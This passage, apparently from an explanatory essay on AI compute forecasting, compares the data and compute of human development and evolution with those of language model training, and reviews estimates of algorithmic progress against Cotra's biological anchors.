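The best-known case is the retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across a young animal's retina about once a minute before it can see. Biologists have found them in chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets. Neighboring cells fire together as a wave passes, which gives the brain a way to work out which cells are neighbors. According to *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 paper, disrupting the waves makes the map from the eye to the visual cortex imprecise. The input a brain region receives also partly determines how it develops. When experimenters rerouted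 nerves from the eye into the hearing pathway, the auditory cortex developed patterns like those normally found in the visual cortex.

*Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* uses the term "innate learning" for cases where the brain learns from examples that the body itself generates through spontaneous activity. Researchers agree that this activity is necessary for normal development, but *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* notes that they still debate exactly what it does.

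Several teams have trained artificial networks on such waves. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) used both simulated waves and recordings from real retinas. The team trained a standard image network to recognize when two altered views came from the same piece of footage, then tested it on ordinary pictures. The training clearly helped the network recognize an object that had moved, but improved general image classification only slightly.

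*ReWaRD* (2023) describes a similar method and reports that in mice, waves moving in a particular direction mimic the flow of images the animal will later see as it moves forward. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models, using up to 160,000 images simulated with settings for chicks.

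These studies suggest that an animal can learn some general facts about vision without any outside data. The slight gain in classification suggests that such training prepares a network to see but teaches it little about the world. Retinal waves can't add information about the world beyond what the genome already supplies. They use computation to turn a compact set of rules into a working circuit.

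That computation is small. Nine months is about 2.4e7 seconds, so even if a fetus's brain ran at the adult rate the whole time, the total would be

2.4e7 × 1e15 = 2.4e16 × 1e6 ≈ 2e22 FLOP

or about 2 percent of the lifetime anchor. Leaving out prenatal brain activity therefore hardly affects that anchor. The sum excludes the chemistry of growth, which engineers would have to simulate only if they wanted to grow a brain the way an embryo does.

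### Whether pretraining or research does evolution's job

Forecasters disagree about whether pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, corresponds to evolution or to a person's learning.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that pretraining corresponds to evolution. Pretraining is slow and expensive, and it compresses a vast amount of human text into parameters, much as evolution compressed ancestral experience into DNA. On this view, a person's learning corresponds to in-context learning. Buckman adds that, under some assumptions, natural selection changes traits on average in the direction that most increases fitness, which makes it a kind of gradient descent, though a far less efficient one.

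Others hold weaker versions of this view. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has placed it somewhere between evolution and human learning.

Buckman acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because large language models have more parameters than the human genome has bases, and a model has far more knowledge at the start of a conversation than a baby does. Pretraining apparently puts much more into a model than evolution puts into a newborn.

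Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks evolution is much closer to a search over network architectures, training settings and reward functions than to pretraining. In his view, the cortex and some other large parts of the brain start out as learning systems with no useful knowledge. The brainstem and hypothalamus have innate circuits, such as the one that triggers vomiting, but he compares these to a thermostat and would not call them knowledge. An inherited design can still have a large effect on what a brain learns. A convolutional network and a fully connected one will learn very different things from the same pictures, but choosing between them isn't pretraining.

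On this view, AI research is the counterpart of evolution. Researchers search for designs mostly by thinking and running experiments, because artificial evolution has not become a dependable way to find good ones, as *Complex computation from developmental priors* observed in 2023.

The size of the genome supports Byrnes's view of what evolution produced. A few megabytes, or even a hundred, could hold a great deal of design but only a tiny share of a brain's connection strengths. Zador's burrowing mice are a reason not to agree with Byrnes completely, because the genome clearly does pass on some quite specific behavior. Buckman's analogy works better as a description of what a randomly initialized model lacks. Pretraining has to supply the general preparation that lets a model learn from a prompt, and evolution gave people something comparable before birth.

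In-context learning makes a clean division harder. It is a way of learning, so it belongs on Byrnes's list of things that evolution searched for, but it came out of pretraining. Research and pretraining therefore each correspond to part of evolution's search, and pretraining also covers much of the learning a person does at school.

For the compute estimate, the two views differ most in who must supply evolution's share of the compute and how often. If pretraining replaces evolution, every training run that starts from random parameters must supply that share again, and one human lifetime's 1e24 FLOP is too low a target. But the largest known run has used only 1e27 FLOP, so developers evidently don't need anything like 1e41 FLOP to get a useful substitute, at least when they have human text to train on.

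If research replaces evolution's search, the compute for that search should count toward research, not toward a training run. Developers need to find a better architecture or learning rule only once, and can then use it in every later model. A single training run should then be compared with the compute a brain uses in a human lifetime, with an allowance for how much worse today's learning methods are than the brain's. A discovery that closed that gap could suddenly reduce the compute needed for training. But such discoveries are very hard to predict, and evolution's 1e41 FLOP is at best a loose upper bound on the compute researchers' experiments will need.

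Under either view, a forecaster should count evolution's contribution only once. If they raise the lifetime estimate because a model must learn in pretraining what a baby inherits, they should not also add compute for evolution's search for the same abilities.

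## Comparing one lifetime of learning with a training run

The lifetime anchor assumes that developers' learning methods will turn out to be about as efficient as a person's. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to go from birth to peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

With Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed, the total could be from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. This total excludes evolution's search, so anyone who uses the anchor has to decide how much extra a network must learn because it inherits nothing.

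### Why Cotra added three orders of magnitude

Cotra set her median for this anchor at roughly 1e27 FLOP, about a thousand times the brain's own total. She called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary, but gave several reasons for an increase.

GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of experience and OpenAI Five on about 200, yet both were far from transformative.

Her tenfold allowance for networks being less efficient than brains also counts roughly twice here, because a larger network needs both more compute per second and more training data.

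Her next reason was an analogy with manufacturing, in which a brain's FLOP/s is like the energy an organ uses and the total FLOP over a lifetime is like the energy needed to make the organ. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies were typically one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy use, but three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. David Schneider-Joseph's objection to such comparisons applies here too.

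Finally, babies may be born with expectations about faces, the edges of objects, simple physics and the structure of language. Even if these expectations were easy to build into a network, researchers might use compute finding out how. Without them, the network might need extra training at the start to catch up.

These reasons overlap. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of data already include whatever it had to learn because it lacked innate knowledge. Multiplying ten times the compute per second by 100 times the experience gives a factor of a thousand, with no separate allowance for innate knowledge. The adjustment is therefore a guess at how far the methods of 2020 fell short overall, and it can't be used to measure what evolution contributed.

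### The market argument against low values

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, the lowest of her six, partly because no company had paid for a training run costing $30 million to $1 billion, though many could have afforded one. AlphaStar's training run, the largest of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run at the higher price had a good chance of producing a transformative model, some company should already have paid for it, and investors should have valued AI companies far more highly. It would also mean that the world economy could jump from 3 percent annual growth to 30 percent without a period of intermediate growth. She didn't think markets were always efficient, but she found this hard to believe.

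She turned the argument into a rule and used it on all six anchors. She set the probability of needing less than 1e23 FLOP to zero, left everything above 1e27 alone, and scaled down the values in between. At 1e24 FLOP about a quarter of the original probability survived, and at 1e25 about half. The rule removed around 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. (She later described the first of these as almost a factor of two, but it is closer to 1.4.)

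GPT-4's training run in 2023 used 21 lifetimes' worth of computation, and GPT-6 Astra's used nearly 1,000. GPT-4 could not do everything a capable 32-year-old can, so the market argument was correct that 1e24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of the time.

The reasoning behind Cotra's discount has held up less well. It relied on companies' spending in 2019 as a good guide to what larger training runs would be worth. Within four years, developers were paying for runs a hundred times the size of AlphaStar's, in the range that Cotra had discounted. They hadn't tried such runs earlier, so they hadn't learned how useful they would be. A lack of spending on a method is much stronger evidence against it if many companies have tried it than if none have.

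The later runs also can't refute the idea that 1e24 FLOP is enough for a good learner. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, that much is enough for people, so a disappointing run of 1e25 FLOP only shows that its method was worse than human learning.

A success at 1e27 FLOP does not confirm the anchor either. Astra's run is very close to Cotra's adjusted median, so if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, the anchor she trusted least came closest. But her median assumed the algorithms of 2020, and OpenAI had six years of later improvements. She was also estimating the compute needed for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which no AI system has yet had. And a successful run does not show that a smaller one would have failed.

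### Words heard, words read and tokens

The gap between people and models looks much larger in data than in compute. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, says that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear or read 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood.

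An adult who reads for two hours a day at four words a second adds only about 10 million words a year to this total. Someone who did this from age 18 to 32, while continuing to hear or read another 2,000 words an hour, would reach roughly half a billion.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists how much data several large open models were trained on. Developers of frontier models rarely publish such figures, but Patel estimates that these models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

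| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Child by age 3 | up to 4e7 |
| Child by age 12 or 13 | about 1e8 |
| Person by age 18 | about 2e8 |
| Keen reader by age 32 | about 5e8 |
| GPT-3 | 3e11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 | 1.5e13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4e13 |

Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 200,000 times as many tokens as the number of words an 18-year-old has heard or read. A token is slightly shorter than a word on average, but that hardly affects the comparison.

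The gap in compute is far smaller because networks do much less computation on each word. By age 18, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s has performed about 6e23 operations, or 3e15 for every word. A model with a trillion parameters, all in use, takes about 6e12 operations to train on one token, which is 500 times fewer. Most of the brain's operations are unrelated to language, so this comparison overstates the difference. Still, it suggests that brains may learn more from each word partly because they do more computation on it.

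### The same comparison in bytes

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a child receives by age four. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15e15 bytes. A training set of 1e13 tokens at 2 bytes each is 2e13 bytes, so by this estimate the child received about 57 times as much data as the model.

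The LessWrong essay extends the comparison to age 12 and corrects several inputs. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, and training sets have grown.

| | LeCun's inputs | Corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information per fiber | 80 bits/s | 10 bits/s |
| Both eyes together | 1.6e8 bits/s | 1.2e7 bits/s |
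| Vision up to age 12 | about 3,450 TB | about 300 TB |
| Text training set | 20 TB | 80 TB |
| Vision divided by text | about 170 | about 4 |

Two bytes per token is a storage size, and text contains much less information than that because it is fairly predictable. At one bit per letter, the estimate for the training set falls to about 20 TB, and the child's data becomes 15 times as large as the model's. Including hearing, touch and balance might double that ratio.

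The model gets hundreds of thousands of times more words than the child, but the child gets 4 to 15 times more bytes, because words are a tiny part of a child's experience. A hundred million words take up about 200 MB, less than a millionth of the 300 TB that the eyes send to the brain.

Neither ratio shows how much useful data a child gets, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, that is about 260 tokens per waking second. The corrected retina figure, at 16 bits per token, would be 750,000 tokens per second. The two sides disagree about how far a second of sight can be compressed without losing anything worth learning, and there is no agreed answer.

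People born blind are the best evidence against giving vision much weight. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong essay, estimates that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes the same argument and adds that many deaf people take in fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images as well as text, a fact the table leaves out.

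This makes it unlikely that the volume of sensory data explains why people learn so efficiently. Sensory experience could still be important, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets answers to questions, and a small amount of the right experience may be enough.

### Networks on a child's word budget

Researchers can test part of this directly by training networks on no more language than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both sizes. Each model could go through its data about ten times, and its overall score was the average of its scores on tests of grammar, meaning and knowledge.

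| Model | Score after 10 million words | Score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new competition entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

Trained on 10 million words, GPT-BERT did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. Its advantage comes from its design and from a training task that mixes predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones. Better methods can therefore replace a tenfold increase in data on these tests, at least at this small scale. More compute didn't reliably help in either version, and neither did ordering the text from easy to hard, as one might for a child.

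Models can learn grammar from surprisingly little data. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, some of the models trained on 100 million words scored close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 competition with the same two word limits, and scores have been similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the competition's leaderboard in early May was 80.75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

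*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) tested four models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has heard. They scored 74 to 78 percent on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but only 52 to 55 percent on EWoK, a test of everyday physical and social knowledge. Guessing scores 50 percent on both. When the models had to keep track of what was in a set of boxes, three of the four did worse than chance. A 12-year-old would find EWoK and the box test easy.

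The small models also don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt with so little training data. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test them that way. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022) on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict that what followed it will follow again. Learning from examples in a prompt depends on these heads, which form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the number of words a three-year-old has heard.

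### What one child's recordings can teach

BabyLM's text includes film subtitles, children's books and a simple encyclopedia, so it is still unlike what a toddler hears. Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake came closer in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), using 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network learned to match each frame with what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

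The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or words, so simple associations can get a learner started on naming things. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data and found that networks could learn words from each of three children's recordings.

These networks still had an advantage no child has, because they went through the same recordings hundreds of times in random order. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a network on a single pass through the video in chronological order, while replaying stored earlier scenes. It did better than other single-pass methods and came much closer to the performance of networks trained on shuffled video. So hundreds of repetitions aren't essential for learning simple words, though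 replay still means training on each scene more than once.

Language beyond simple naming is harder to learn from such recordings. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained separate models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. GPT-2 scored 55 percent on a grammar test when trained on one family's transcripts (142,000 tokens on average) and 67 percent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens together. Guessing would score 50 percent. Its world knowledge score stayed at 50 percent throughout. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that such models become specialized in the speech of the child whose recordings they learned from. A table of five-word sequences reproduced much of this pattern, which suggests that the models had mostly learned which words tend to appear near each other.

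The recordings cover only a fraction of a child's life, so these experiments can't show what a network would learn from all of it. Frank's work on vocabulary avoids this problem by comparing how learning speeds up. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, and fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as

odds ∝ age^κ

If every hour of listening contributed equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between a child's first and second birthdays. The fitted values were between 10.6 and 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds rise about 1,500-fold over the same year. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

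Frank then trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and its κ stayed around 1, meaning it needed about as much evidence to learn a new word late in training as early on. This difference is evidence that children not only start out well but also become better learners as they go. Frank suggests that they improve because their brains mature, with faster processing and better memory, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. Evolution would be largely responsible for the brain maturation, since genes control much of it. Using known language to learn new words looks more like in-context learning, which GPT-2 had far too little data to develop. But parents' reports also reflect how talkative a child is, and no experiment has yet tested what causes the acceleration.

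### Games with two hours of practice

Games allow a stricter comparison because researchers can give people and programs the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. According to the LessWrong essay, EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, reached a median score 1.29 times the human baseline. It beat that baseline in 15 of the 26 games.

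The program started from random parameters, while the people it played against had years of experience of seeing and moving. It made up for this by learning a model of each game and using it to plan, simulating moves before making them. It also reanalyzed old games as it improved, to learn more from them.

In Asterix, a fast game with frequent points, the program scored 62,000 and the human scored 8,500. In Private Eye, where points come rarely and only after long exploration, the program scored 100 and the human scored about 70,000. A person who sees a locked door guesses that there is a key somewhere, but a program that has to discover doors and keys by accident may never earn a point to learn from.

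Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on such guesses. They made the ladders, spikes and keys in a simple platform game unrecognizable but kept its rules the same. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the hardest version, and many resorted to memorizing moves. Removing the same kinds of clues from a related game barely affected a learning program, except when objects that worked the same way no longer looked alike.

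Tsividis and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach, building expectations about objects, physics, other agents and goals into a program by hand. The program learned new Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that prior expectations explain most of people's advantage in simple games. But all the human players were adults, so the experiments can't show whether those expectations came from evolution or from childhood.

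Byrnes objects to counting only real play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself, and he thinks that number matters even if the program could have simulated nearly all of them internally. When people replay a memory or imagine a chess position, they mostly stop attending to the world, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. His point is fair for comparing brains with machines. It also means that "sample-efficient" programs often need less data because they use more compute, and the lifetime anchor is supposed to estimate compute.

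### Two readings of the gap

In an essay first published as *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel says he thinks people and current models learn in fundamentally different ways. One objection he considers is that evolution did our pretraining, so a model's trillions of tokens only make up for what a baby inherits. He answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network's parameters, so evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning.

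His better argument concerns what happens after pretraining. If the trillions of tokens really do replace evolution, a pretrained model should learn each further skill about as easily as an educated person does. But developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, far more teachers than a programmer needs to learn a new language, and reinforcement learning can make a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

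He also answers the suggestion that models would learn as efficiently as people if they were as large as brains. A standard scaling law, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, gives a language model's error as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. When a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with no change in the error. The data needed would then fall by

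1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times

Patel rounds this to ten. Even if the formula holds this far outside the range it was fitted on, size can't explain a 200,000-fold gap.

The LessWrong essay argues that the gap comes mostly from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Experiments that start a network from random parameters and count every example also measure how long it takes to learn those earlier skills. A pretrained model, by contrast, can learn quickly from its prompt. For instance, it can use a new programming interface after reading the manual once.

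The essay adds that developers have had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text has been cheaper than the computation needed to get more from old text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equivalent amount of new text. In one experiment it describes, a model wrote new documents related to those in its training set and then trained on them. This gave up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Most such methods use more compute for each real example, so the essay predicts that human-like data efficiency will make training more expensive.

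Byrnes accepts that the usual driving comparison is unfair, but he thinks a fair one leads to much the same conclusion. A fair comparison would give an existing learning algorithm 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. If that produced a good driver, somebody would have done it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He concludes that brains can do something that no current algorithm can, even with the same data.

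The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 with about two years of varied driving experience would have a 60 percent chance of learning to drive as well as a person. Such a model would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a Tesla. The reply depends on an experiment that nobody has done. Byrnes's argument has the same weakness as Cotra's market argument, since both assume that a method fails if nobody has made it work.

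They also draw very different conclusions about compute. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could be enough to train human-level AI. At 1e14 FLOP/s, such a chip would take about 300 years to perform 1e24 operations, so his guess implies that the lifetime anchor is much too high. He says his guess rests mainly on a low estimate of the brain's computation, and only partly on how efficiently people learn. The essay estimates that training will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best such chip could supply.

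Models can learn within a prompt, which is the main reason not to accept Patel's argument in full. He measures the cost of new skills by what developers spend on making them permanent and reliable for millions of users, and his evidence is job advertisements and the revenue of data companies. A programmer who has just picked up a new language isn't reliable in that sense either. But learning within a prompt doesn't fully answer him, because what the model learns is temporary, and it gains the ability to learn this way only after training on far more text than any child hears. Developers do need many examples to teach a skill by changing the parameters, and a shortage of inherited knowledge doesn't obviously explain why.

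### Separating inherited structure from better learning rules

Much of the 200,000-fold gap in words is unrelated to evolution, because a frontier model learns dozens of languages and the knowledge used in thousands of professions, which nobody does in a lifetime. The brain's larger size might account for a factor of about ten if the scaling law holds. Evolution produced that larger network, but developers can build one without repeating the search.

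Evolution's search could plausibly account for the preparation that lets a child learn quickly from the start. The best available measure of that preparation is the roughly hundredfold gap between the 40 million words a three-year-old has heard and the billions of tokens a network needs before it begins to learn from its prompt. This is an upper estimate of evolution's contribution, because toddlers also have three years of seeing and handling things. Small language models' lack of everyday knowledge could likewise come from lacking either what children inherit or what they experience.

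Evolution also found the brain's learning rules, and for a forecaster these are quite different from inherited expectations. Suppose that a learner needs P examples for general preparation and m more for each new skill, so that k skills take

P + k × m

Inherited expectations mainly reduce P, and developers can make up for the lack of them by pretraining once. A better learning rule would reduce m for every skill, and ordinary pretraining might not provide it, however much developers do. But good preparation also reduces m, so the fact that people learn new skills quickly doesn't show that they have a better learning rule.

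Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tried to give networks useful starting weights before training them on language. They first trained the networks to predict piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to simple rules), then trained them on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these networks matched the final error of a network that skipped the first stage, using about 60 percent as many tokens, counting both stages. But they did no better on most language tests, and extra English text helped much more.

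The LessWrong essay reports a more favorable result from Lee and colleagues (2026). Their network learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster after training on cellular automata, and it gained more from the automata than from ten times as much ordinary web text. Either way, the savings are less than twofold, so artificial preparation of this kind is still very far from closing a hundredfold gap. But evolution may have found much better preparation than music or cellular automata.

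A clearer experiment would vary the preparation and the learning rule separately. Researchers could start half of a set of same-sized networks from random parameters and half from a prepared state. Within each half, some would learn by ordinary gradient descent and others by a rival method, such as one that replays memories and plans. All would get the same experience, followed by a series of tasks unlike anything in it. If preparation is what matters, the prepared networks should start ahead and then improve at the same rate as the others. Shuvaev and colleagues saw this pattern in networks they grew from a compressed genome. If the rule is what matters, networks using the better rule should need fewer examples for every new task, whatever state they started in.

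The comparison with people or animals has to start at birth, because adults have already learned from years of experience. Newly hatched chicks would suit this, since experimenters can control everything they see from their first day and show a network the same images. If a network with built-in structure and an ordinary learning rule kept up with the chicks, inherited structure would be enough to explain their advantage. If every such network fell further behind with each new task, the chicks would probably have a better learning rule.

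Training the networks would take little compute. A BabyLM model with 120 million parameters that processes a billion words takes about 1e18 FLOP, which a modern chip can perform in under an hour. It is harder to know what preparation to give the networks, because one that performs worse than the chick may only have had a poor imitation of what the chick inherits.

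## Applying algorithmic progress to each estimate

Cotra stated all six of her compute requirements for the algorithms of 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to train the same ability with less computation, so each requirement should be lower in 2026 than it was in 2020. If the compute needed halves every h years, the requirement in year t is

requirement(t) = requirement(2020) × 2^(−(t − 2020) / h)

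until researchers run out of improvements. This fall is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters also express it as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. A run of 1e27 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 1e28 effective FLOP. A forecaster can lower the requirement or raise the compute, but doing both would count the same gain twice.

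### The measurement Cotra started from

Cotra's main evidence was an OpenAI study of image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). It measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of pictures in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each reached that accuracy. To estimate the computation each network needed, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through it.

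EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the computation. Over seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

The result depends somewhat on training choices. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the training data as after the full 90, and stopping at 62 would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The rate of progress also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

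Hernandez and Brown thought their method probably missed the largest gains, because it measures progress only after some system can already do the task. Nobody knows how much compute the methods before AlexNet would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

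Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with the compute needed halving every two to three years for five of her anchors and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasoning that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. She thought such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, like vision, language and movement. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast.

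### Later estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate for the kind of system that now matters most. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which parameters (N) and data (D) become more valuable each year:

L = A / (N × nᵗ)^α + B / (D × dᵗ)^β

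The new variables are t, the number of years since the start, and n and d, the yearly gains for parameters (N) and data (D). Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, compute efficiency improves by a factor of n × d each year.

The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year that is usually rounded to threefold. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is a reduction of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

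Even the wide interval omits some uncertainty, because the method falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower for this reason.

A simpler method is to find pairs of models with similar abilities and compare their training compute and release dates. With few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

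More recent estimates are mostly higher than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability, and its main method gives about sixfold. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Epoch's estimate includes gains in training after the text-prediction stage, which Ho and colleagues excluded, but there is little public data on those gains.

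Most of the gap between Cotra's assumption and these numbers comes from relying on an image classifier, and only a small part comes from her caution. Over six years, a requirement falls 8-fold if it halves every two years, 23-fold if it halves every 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown, and 729-fold if it falls threefold a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress at the frontier was faster because there was more room for it.

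### Gains that depend on scale and data

A few changes may account for most of the gains, so a yearly rate can make progress look steadier than it was. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold.

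The team then trained both types of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the 1.3e22 FLOP that the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains were:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from correcting an influential 2020 rule that gave models too many parameters for their data
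- 2.6-fold from everything else the team included

These gains multiply to about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At small scales, the total was less than 100-fold. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters.

This matters for the biological anchors because the transformer dates from 2017 and was already among the algorithms of 2020, Cotra's base year. Its growing advantage over the LSTM therefore doesn't count as progress since then. The other two items together come to less than a 10-fold gain by 2023, and some of that came before 2020. Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts transformers to illustrate how measured progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at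 about twofold.

Their experiments did not vary the training data, which may have contributed more than the networks' design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using publicly known designs and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two.

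This experiment used at most 1e19 FLOP per model, so it could have missed gains that appear only in large models. Patel and Han also argue that better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs workable. A measure of compute saved at a fixed level of performance does not include that benefit.

The next table applies each rate to the evolution anchor for six years, simply to show how much the choice matters.

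| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Evolution anchor in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.4 | 1e40 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 7e39 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 4e39 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1e39 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 1e38 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2e36 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1e35 |

### Training efficiency and the price of an answer

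Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That cost is the price of running a finished model, so the rate should not be used to lower a training requirement. Doing so would lower the evolution anchor from 1e41 FLOP in 2020 to 2e34 in 2026, nearly four orders of magnitude below what a threefold annual reduction would give.

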